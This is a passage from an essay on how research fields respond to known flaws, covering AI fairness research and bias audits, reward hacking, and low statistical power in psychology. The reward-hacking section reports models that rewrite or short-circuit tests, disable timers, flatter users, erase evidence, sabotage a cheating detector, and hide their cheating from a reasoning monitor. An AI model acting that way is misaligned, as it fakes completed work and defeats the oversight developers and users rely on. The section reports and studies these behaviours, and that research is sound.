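For *Whose fairness?*, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) collected 692 papers on AI bias. The number published each year grew gradually to 53 in 2021, then jumped to 145 in 2023 and reached 156 in 2025. The jump came about six years after the COMPAS investigation, as large language models were spreading, and papers on those models made up much of it. Language models may therefore have brought more researchers to the problem than the investigation did.

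These counts come from a selected collection, so they don't show fairness's share of machine learning research. A rough upper limit on that share comes from *Responsible AI* (2025) by Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracks AI. It counted 1,278 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2024. That is about 11% of the 12,026 papers that *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* counted at five conferences that year, though the two sets of conferences may differ. Fairness must have had a smaller share, because responsible AI also includes subjects such as privacy and transparency.

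Fairness research grew from almost nothing in 2011 and very probably passes the test for a pivot, but its share may no longer be rising. Responsible AI papers increased by 29% between 2023 and 2024, while the fairness papers that Shrestha and colleagues collected increased by only 6%.

### What companies did after an audit named them

Joy Buolamwini began testing face analysis software in 2016 for her master's thesis at MIT, after having trouble with face detection systems herself, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru presented the resulting study, *Gender Shades*, at the first FAT* conference. They had tested whether programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++, could tell men from women in photographs of members of parliament. They chose photographs that included many women and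 many people with dark skin, because the usual test collections contained few of either.

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and named them publicly two months later. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

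| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates fell too.

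Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so we can't compare how much the two sets of companies improved. The named companies might also have improved without an audit. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and the companies the audit had not named still had gaps like those the named companies had a year earlier, so publicity probably made a difference. The named companies acted within months once a flaw threatened their reputation, as Microsoft had after Code Red.

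The improvement was real, but it was limited to judging a person's sex from a photograph. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs, including many that check whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. A false match can lead the police to the wrong person, a much more serious mistake than misjudging someone's sex.

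The companies seem to have relied largely on more varied training photographs, which created a new problem with consent. IBM built a collection of faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them. In June 2020, during protests over racial justice, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon stopped letting police use its product for at least a year.

### The measurable part of fairness

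In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues argued that almost all the field's papers defined the problem too narrowly, because they considered a model, its inputs and its outputs but left out the people and institutions that use it. Selbst and colleagues worked in the field themselves and thought most of its individual papers were excellent on their own terms.

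One example is a risk score with a mathematical guarantee of fairness. The guarantee depends on judges following the score, but some ignore it, and others may depart from it more often for defendants of one race. The guarantee can then fail even if the program works as promised. Researchers would also have to study the judges to find out whether defendants are treated fairly.

Another example comes from employment law. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for another. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of black applicants, the ratio is 70%, which is below the limit. Researchers turned this limit into a formal measure of bias. In court, however, showing that the ratio is below the limit is only the first step. The employer can argue that its test is relevant to the job, and the applicant can reply that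 the employer refused to use an equally effective test that discriminates less. A program can keep the ratio above 80% without assessing whether the test is relevant or whether a less discriminatory one would work as well.

Fairness researchers can reply that companies and lawmakers respond to measurements. A company can easily dismiss a general complaint that its software is unfair, but *Gender Shades* gave error rates for each group, which the companies could check. Campaigners and members of Congress used the results to argue for limits on face recognition, and San Francisco and several other cities restricted it. Since 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits comparing how often the tools select people from different groups. Both the audits and the law needed some agreed way to measure bias.

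I find this reply convincing about the value of measurement, but it doesn't fully answer Selbst and colleagues.

A narrow audit can lead companies to improve their systems only for the groups and tasks it covers. It also doesn't resolve whether courts should use risk scores at all. Test researchers in the 1970s similarly developed a lasting method for checking individual questions but did not agree on whether a test as a whole was fair.

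Language models can improve on bias tests while the underlying bias remains. Stanford HAI reported that bias scores had improved on standard tests, but that models trained to avoid open bias still associated negative words with black people more often and preferred men for leadership roles. We would expect this if developers had mainly removed the kinds of bias that the tests detect. According to AI News, Stanford's 2026 report found that most leading models had no published results on fairness tests.

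### Law and funding in 2025 and 2026

In 2024 Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement in April 2026. The state replaced the law in May, before it had taken effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) noted that the new version drops the duty of care and the requirement to assess a system's impact.

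The replacement applies from January 2027 to decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), companies must tell people when they use an automated system, explain its role in an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

These rules deal with procedure, which Selbst and colleagues thought the field's formulas neglected. But they mostly help one person at a time. A woman rejected by a program can ask for a review, but she can't tell from her own case whether it rejects women twice as often as men, because that requires comparing whole groups. Older laws against discrimination still apply, though they are harder to use if nobody has made the comparison.

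The European Union has kept its main requirements for high-risk AI but postponed them from August 2026. Leaseurope (2026), a trade association, gives the new dates as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into other products. The stand-alone systems include AI used in employment, education and credit decisions, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment that postponed the rules also makes some audits easier. An auditor can't compare error rates by race without knowing or estimating people's race, and the amendment widens the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

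The American government has turned against much of this work. Associated Press' *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department had deleted mentions of AI fairness from an appeal for research partners. A House committee also subpoenaed 15 technology companies about their past efforts to reduce bias, according to The Star's *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias. However, FedScoop reported that a reorganized NIST consortium still has a group working on bias in generative AI.

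Researchers have also lost funding. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major funder of American university research, began cancelling grants that no longer fitted its priorities. One cancelled grant funded a computer scientist's research on how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Federal science cuts roil university labs*. The New York Times (2025) later put the total at more than 1,400 grants, worth over $1 billion. The total covers many subjects, so it doesn't show how much fairness research lost.

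The field is nevertheless unusually exposed to American policy. Shrestha and colleagues found that researchers in the United States were first authors on 48.7% of the papers they collected, and on 58.3% of those about general methods, which researchers elsewhere often adopt. The number of papers had not fallen by 2025, but many of that year's papers reported work that began before the cuts.

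## Reward hacking: whether research follows when the flaw spoils the product

Companies needed outside pressure to improve biased software because it mostly harms people who neither build nor buy it, but they have their own reasons to fix reward hacking. An AI system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure its developers use to train or test it but doesn't do what they wanted the measure to capture. If a customer asks a coding model to repair a program and the model rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes, the company has sold something that doesn't work. Researchers had known about the flaw for decades before it spoiled any products, and most of them treated it as a curiosity.

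### The bicycle that went in circles

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, for each. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat actions that led to more reward. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used this method to teach an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal.

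An agent that steers at random almost never reaches a distant goal, so it gets very little reward to learn from. Researchers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

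The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give a simplified version with numbers. The agent loses 1 point for every step, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each step towards it. A step forward and then a step back earn (3 − 1) − 1 = 1 point. Since the ride ends at the goal, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough will earn more than one that arrives.

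A year after the bicycle experiment, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such bonuses safely. The designer gives every position s a value Φ(s), and a move from s to s′ earns the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward then earns 3 and a step back loses 3, so the bonuses on any route that returns to its start add up to zero, and going back and forth only loses points. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which behaviour is best, and that any other kind might change it, unless the designer knows more about the task.

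This removed the cause of the circling much faster than programmers dealt with buffer overflows. But the proof covers only bonuses added to a correct reward. If the main reward is wrong, the best behaviour under it is still wrong after the bonus is added.

### Why researchers found it amusing

Similar stories accumulated for years. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collected 32 of them from over 50 researchers who evolve programs by repeatedly keeping the ones that score best. It compares these programs to lawyers who find loopholes. In one well-known case, researchers tried to evolve a circuit that kept time but got a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

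The most famous example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which described an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. OpenAI called this "harmless and amusing" in a video game but warned that the same mistake could be dangerous elsewhere.

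Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of such cases in 2018, and even the games site Kotaku wrote about it. By 2020 the list had about 60 entries. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explained why people who design learning algorithms might not see a problem. These designers use a game to test whether an agent can maximize a score, and an agent that does so through a loophole passes. One agent was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It turned the red block upside down instead, which counted as a success for the algorithm by the field's usual measure.

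The flaw was also easy to deal with, because a researcher who noticed an agent going in circles could rewrite the reward and retrain the agent. This fits Shah's view that researchers leave a flaw alone while it does little harm.

### What *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* tried to change

In 2016 public discussion of AI accidents was mostly about superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) thought that such scenarios led to vague speculation and that researchers could make more progress by studying practical failures of current methods. They wanted to give mainstream researchers problems that were "ready for experimentation today". Several contributors worked at Google and OpenAI, and one was Paul Christiano.

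The paper describes five problems, using an office-cleaning robot as its example. The robot might:

- break a vase because nobody told it not to (side effects);
- close its eyes because it earns reward for seeing no mess (reward hacking);
- take shortcuts because people can rarely check its work properly;
- try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in a socket;
- fail in a factory because it learned to clean in an office.

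The last two problems already had a large literature in machine learning. Reward hacking had much less, and most of it was theoretical. Amodei and colleagues suspected that people saw each case as one designer's mistake. They argued that the cases had general causes, which made reward hacking a proper research subject. One cause is that a robot can judge its work only through imperfect sensors. Another is that a measure can stop tracking the goal once an agent pursues it hard enough. For example, a robot that uses more bleach usually cleans more, but one rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

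The paper described ten remedies as likely to reduce the problem but not fully solve it. One was to combine several different rewards, which would be harder to exploit than a single reward. Another was a "trip wire", a loophole that designers deliberately leave in place and monitor to detect whether an agent exploits it. The paper warned that a sufficiently capable agent might recognize and avoid the trip wire.

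*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to this 2016 paper. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed that AI systems learn their rewards from people's judgements, but called loopholes in the learned reward possibly the "greatest weakness" of the idea. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues still considered the problem far from solved. Many of the researchers who wrote about it in these years worked on safety at OpenAI or DeepMind. The 2016 paper gave them a shared agenda, but it seems to have drawn in far less of the rest of machine learning than adversarial examples did.

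### How far a measure can be pushed

The theory did advance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a stand-in for the true reward *unhackable* if raising the expected score on it can never lower the expected true reward.

Very few stand-ins meet this standard. Suppose people care equally about a clean kitchen and a clean bedroom, but robots are rewarded only for the kitchen. One robot cleans the kitchen on 50% of days and the bedroom on 90%. Another cleans the kitchen on 60% of days and never cleans the bedroom. The second scores higher on the stand-in but does much worse overall. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a pair of behaviours always exists if an agent may choose its actions at random with any probabilities, unless the stand-in ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward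 does or one of the two rewards gives all behaviour the same score. The proof doesn't show how often training leads an agent to the worse behaviour.

Chatbot developers can't ask a person to rate every answer during training, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's ratings. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), researchers had found by 2020 that language models trained with reward models often produced text that the reward model scored highly but people rated badly.

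Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this decline sets in. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of those comparisons to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected or trained for answers that the small models scored highly and checked how the large model scored them.

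One of their methods was *best-of-n* sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. A larger n moves the chosen answers further from what the model would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward follows the curve

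true reward = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. At d = α/β the whole gain has gone. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from (n, approximate) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
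| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The small model's own score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using n up to 1,000, then tested it at up to 60,000, where it still predicted the results well. When they used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n, the true reward also rose and then fell, but along a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d).

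Larger reward models and more data led to better true scores. A common safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, had no more effect than stopping training early. Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. No people took part in the experiment, so it leaves out the mistakes people make when rating answers.

Some newer methods, which train a chatbot directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that performance grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of human comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. As long as log M is smaller, going from 10,000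 comparisons to 100 million doubles it and improves performance by only about 40%.

### Coding models that cheated and a chatbot that flattered

By 2025 companies were training models heavily on tasks whose results a computer can check. A coding model, for instance, earns its reward when its program passes tests. This training made coding models much better, but it also gave them many more opportunities to cheat.

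In March 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to hack its reward during training. One trick was to make the program exit with a success signal before all the tests had run. A second model, used as a monitor, caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's written reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. When the researchers penalized the first model for reasoning about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor missed much of the cheating.

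A month later, on 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, more flattering. The new model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the added reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check.

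OpenAI had tested the update before release. The usual measures looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By Sunday 27 April the company had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It promised to test for flattery in future and to let behaviour problems block a release.

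In June 2025, METR, an organization that independently tests AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that OpenAI's o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Reward hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30%. On one task, o3 eventually cheated every time. METR suggested that the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring program there, though the tasks were also harder.

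In one case, METR asked o3 to write a fast program and planned to compare its output with a known answer. The model's program found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled the timer so that the program seemed to take almost no time. METR then asked o3 ten times whether such a plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Unlike the agent that steered the boat in CoastRunners, which had no concept of a race, o3 could recognize that such behavior was not what the user wanted.

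Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR thought the model could probably tell that this scenario was contrived, and METR considered most of the cheating fairly harmless because the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

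A study by Anthropic in November suggests that reward hacking can lead to worse problems than broken programs. Researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks with known loopholes. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing coding tasks. When asked to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations but not in all longer tasks. It worked better to say in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour mostly did not appear.

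### The dates and the cause of the surge

| Date | Event | Years since 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| First description | The bicycle experiment, 1998 | 0 |
| Working demonstration | The bicycle experiment, 1998 | 0 |
| Public harm | The GPT-4o update, 2025 | 27 |
| Research surge | About 2025 | about 27 |
| Fix in general use | None by late 2026 | 28 so far |

The first date could be much earlier, because economists have known since the 1970s that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target (Goodhart's law). Starting from *Concrete Problems* instead would shorten the lag before the surge to about nine years.

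The date of the surge is a judgement based on a run of new tests and data sets, since there seems to be no yearly count of papers on reward hacking to compare with the growth of the field. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives coding models tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by breaking a rule. *SpecBench* (2026) measures reward hacking in long coding projects and cites a data set of 331 hackable tasks with 3,632 recorded exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) still calls the methods for measuring reward hacking underdeveloped. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) now describes the flaw as "a practical daily issue, not only an alignment issue".

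Damage to developers' own work is a better explanation for the surge than public harm, which probably did not start it. Baker and colleagues published their work a month before the GPT-4o update, and Gao and Schulman had studied the problem at OpenAI three years earlier. A model that cheats in training wastes expensive computing time, and one that cheats on a test leads its developers to overestimate it. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), for example, came out of work to build training tasks for coding agents. It found models searching a project's stored history for the finished answer and, if there was none, searching the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests.

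The surge also depended on more capable models. The agents of 2016 could exploit a badly designed game, but they couldn't rewrite the program that scored them. Later agents could, and they were also much more valuable to customers, so ability, harm and commercial interest increased together. Researchers could also switch to this subject easily, because someone who already builds coding tests needs few new skills to build one that catches cheating.

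METR thought developers had some incentive to fix reward hacking because it clearly hurts users and therefore profits. That holds for a coding customer with a broken program, but it is less clear for flattery, which many people enjoy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of its release process. The commercial incentive was therefore weakest where the faulty measure was customers' approval. OpenAI withdrew the update within days even though early users had preferred it, but it might have kept an update that flattered users less.

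### Whether the fixes reach the cause

When somebody finds a loophole in the scoring program, METR recommends closing it rather than punishing the model for using it. Punishment can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect, much as Wentworth had warned about human feedback. Closing loopholes removes the cause one case at a time, and developers face the same difficulty as Anderson's defender, who has to find the one bug the attacker will use. Skalse and colleagues proved that a measure that is even slightly wrong can always have another loophole.

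Newer models do cheat less on the tests that companies publish. Anthropic released a system card, a report on a model's testing, for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An online digest of the card, *Reward Hacking*, gives the share of impossible tasks on which each model cheated:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
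| Computer use, neutral instructions | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Telling Opus 4.6 not to cheat seems to have made it cheat more on the computer-use tasks, whereas Mythos Preview cheated less after the warning on both tests. Cheating rates on these tests are far higher than in everyday use because none of the tasks can be completed honestly. Even so, a model that cheats on a fifth of impossible coding problems after a warning still has the flaw.

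A month later METR released a report on risks from companies' internal models. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two cases from it. An Anthropic agent cheated although its instructions forbade workarounds. An OpenAI model ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase evidence of how it reached its answer. METR did not think the models could hide such behaviour on a large scale, but the second case is closer to the concealed cheating METR had warned about in 2025 than to o3's open cheating.

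OpenAI reported the largest improvement in September 2026. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, it built a test to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did.

Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that finding no failures in its tests did not show that the model would be reliable elsewhere. It told readers to consider the results alongside evidence that the model can sometimes tell when it is being tested, and it expanded a section on models that reason about how they will be graded. A model that recognizes a test can pass it and still cheat in ordinary work, the same weakness Amodei and colleagues had seen in their trip wires ten years earlier.

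## Statistical power and misidentified cell lines: known flaws that fields left alone

A company loses customers when its coding model cheats, but scientists can build good careers on unreliable findings. Two flaws that made findings unreliable persisted for about half a century after researchers had measured them. Many psychology experiments were too small to detect the effects being studied, and many biologists worked on mislabeled cells. Researchers could have reduced either flaw without inventing anything new, so both are good tests of whether clear evidence is enough to make a field respond.

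### Experiments that were too small

Statistical power is the probability that a study gets a statistically significant result when the effect it looks for is real. A result usually counts as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

Suppose a training course really does raise IQ by 7.5 points. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the effect is half a standard deviation, which Cohen (1992), in *A Power Primer*, calls a medium effect. A psychologist compares 20 people who took the course with 20 who did not:

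1. The difference between the two averages varies by luck, with a standard error of 15 × √(2/20), or about 4.7 points.
2. To be significant, the difference has to be about 2.02 times the standard error, or 9.6 points.
3. The true difference is only 7.5 points, so the study will find one of 9.6 or more only about 34% of the time.

About two in three such studies will miss the effect. The others will generally exaggerate it, because only a difference of about 9.6 points or more counts as a finding. According to Cohen's table, the psychologist needs 64 people in each group to reach the usual target of 80% power.

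Low power also means that a larger share of significant results are false. If psychologists test 1,000 ideas and 100 of them are true, they will get about 45 false positives, which is 5% of the other 900. With 80% power they will also find 80 real effects, so 36% of their positive results will be false. With 24% power they will find only 24 real effects, and the false share rises to 65%.

Jacob Cohen, a psychologist at New York University, published the first survey of statistical power in 1962. He found that studies in the 1960 volume of a leading journal had an average power of 0.48 for a medium effect, meaning they had about an even chance of detecting one. He blamed the difficulty of the mathematics, and in 1969 he published a handbook for readers who had taken only an introductory statistics course.

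The handbook went through several editions but made little difference. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (1989), in *Do studies of statistical power have an effect on the power of studies?*, re-examined the same journal. Median power had fallen from 0.46 in 1960 to 0.37 in 1984 because some researchers had adopted stricter significance tests without enlarging their samples. Only two of 64 experiments mentioned power. Rossi (1990), in *Statistical Power of Psychological Research*, found higher power, 0.57, in three journals from 1982, but only 0.17 for small effects. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, combined 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 1960 and 2011. Average power to detect a small effect was 0.24, with no sign of improvement over the period.

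By 1992 Cohen was puzzled that researchers still neglected statistical power, even though methodologists all agreed it mattered and about a dozen computer programs could calculate it. He noted that even the t test, now a standard tool, had taken some 40 years to get into psychology textbooks. He then tried again to persuade researchers with a five-page guide.

### How careless methods spread

Smaldino and McElreath attributed the problem to rewards rather than ignorance. Universities hire and promote people partly by how many papers they publish, and journals prefer positive results. The number of papers therefore serves as a stand-in for good science that is easy to exploit, as in reward hacking. Bad methods can spread even if nobody exploits it on purpose, because if careless laboratories publish more, more of their students will get jobs and teach the same habits.

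They tested this reasoning in a simulation of 100 laboratories, in which one new idea in ten is true. Each laboratory has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort prevents false positives but takes time. With *W* as the chance of detecting a true effect, the formulas are

chance of starting a study at each step = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

false positive rate = *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*)

Here is what the formulas imply for two laboratories that both have a *W* of 0.8, over 1,000 steps:

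| | Careful (*e* = 75) | Careless (*e* = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 625 | 765 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Real effects published | 50 | 61 |
| False findings published | 28 | 138 |

In the simulation, a careless laboratory publishes two and a half times as many papers as a careful one, and 69% of its papers are wrong. At the end of each step, one of the older laboratories closes. The most successful of ten laboratories picked at random founds a new one, which copies its founder's methods with occasional small changes. Over many generations, effort falls to almost nothing, even though no laboratory cheats.

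Smaldino and McElreath then let laboratories check each other's work. A laboratory whose finding failed a check lost 100 times what the paper had earned. This slowed the decline but did not stop it, even when half of all studies were checks. By luck, some careless laboratories were never caught, and those were the ones others copied.

Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its written description and found a coding error in the original. In the corrected version, effort still collapses, and laboratories increasingly run replications because these are always publishable. For a brief period they do almost nothing else, then they return to careless new work.

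The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not that it caused low power in psychology. It includes only a general level of care, not sample size. *Reproducibility of science* (2018) describes a model that fits the case more closely. In that model, researchers maximize their career success by running small studies with 10 to 40% power, and about half of what they publish is wrong. Most of the low power figures that Cohen and his successors measured fall in or near the 10 to 40% range.

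### What changed after 2011

In 2011 the social psychologist Daryl Bem published nine experiments in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, one of his field's best journals, that seemed to show that people can sense the future. He had used the field's ordinary methods. Smaldino and McElreath note that the journal refused at the time to publish failed replications of studies it had printed. That same year Joseph Simmons and colleagues used common shortcuts in data analysis to produce the false finding that listening to a Beatles song made students younger. They proposed several rules, including a minimum of 20 people per group. *Power to Detect What?* now lists that minimum among the rules of thumb that psychologists should improve on. In the IQ example, 20 people per group gave a power of 34%.

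In 2015 a large group called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published experiments and judged that only 39 had replicated. These failures had an effect that Cohen's surveys did not, because each applied to a particular finding, often a famous one, and newspapers reported them. A psychologist could accept from Cohen's surveys that the average study was weak and still trust the findings that mattered to their own work.

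Journals then began to change what they rewarded. In a *registered report*, reviewers judge a study's plan, and the journal agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers and found that the data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Some of that gap may arise because researchers choose the format for replications and other ideas they doubt, but it is hard to believe that all of it does. A small parapsychology journal had already used a very similar format for 17 years, starting in the 1970s.

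Preregistration is a weaker reform and had less effect. Many psychologists now record their study plans in public beforehand, but they get no promise of publication. *Preregistration in practice* compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 matched studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies included a power calculation more often but reported positive results just as often. Smaldino and McElreath's model suggests a reason, since it predicts decline if negative results are hard to publish or if careless work is faster. Preregistration changes neither condition, while registered reports remove the first.

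Some journals also made authors justify their sample sizes. The share of psychology articles with a power calculation rose from 9.5% in 2015–16 to 30% in 2020–21, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evolution of Power Analysis Practices*, but the share hardly changed in educational psychology.

Samples grew as well. The median study in social psychology had 80 to 100 participants for most of the decade to 2014 and now has about 250, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began*. Samples in other areas are 50 to 100% larger than a decade ago. *Journal N-Pact Factors From 2011 to 2019* reported that by 2019 the average study in eight of nine social and personality journals had at least 80% power to detect a correlation of 0.20, which is between small and medium on Cohen's scale. In most of those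 journals, the average study in 2011 had less than 80% power to detect it.

The crisis may not be the only reason samples grew. During the same years, psychologists started recruiting participants online, which made large samples much cheaper for experiments that fit in a web survey. Social psychology has many such experiments, and its samples grew the most. Clinical psychologists often need patients, who are harder to recruit, and *An N-pact factor for clinical psychological research* (2019) found little improvement in their sample sizes, although these were larger to begin with.

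Whether the new samples are large enough depends on how big the real effects are. A study with 250 people in two equal groups will nearly always detect a medium effect, but its power to detect a small one is about 35%, no higher than the power of a study with 20 people per group to detect a medium one. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tried to replicate 58 psychology papers from 2009 to 2018 and succeeded with 49%. The median correlation was 0.29 in the original studies and 0.11 in the replications, close to the 0.10 that Cohen calls small. False findings pull the replication median down, so real effects are probably somewhat larger. Still, many studies of the new size may have too little power to detect the effects they test for.

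Across all the fields that Tyner and colleagues covered, later papers did not replicate significantly more often than earlier ones. Their sample ends in 2018, when many of the reforms had only just begun, so we can't infer from it how well papers from the 2020s will replicate.

Psychology has partly shifted toward rewarding stronger statistical evidence. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) examined over 240,000 articles and found that those with statistically stronger results now get more citations and more often appear in top journals. But researchers at the highest-ranked universities still tend to publish the statistically weakest results. Bogdan attributes about two thirds of this tendency to their preference for subtle and expensive topics.

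### Cells with the wrong labels

Biologists study cancer and other diseases in *cell lines*, populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The first human line, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer in 1951, and laboratories shared it informally.

HeLa cells grow unusually fast, so a stray droplet can ruin another culture. *Rapid detection of low‐level HeLa cell contamination in cell culture* explains that the faster-growing cells eventually replace the others. If HeLa cells double every day and the other cells every two days, the descendants of a single HeLa cell among a million others will make up half the culture after 40 days, and the flask will still have its original label.

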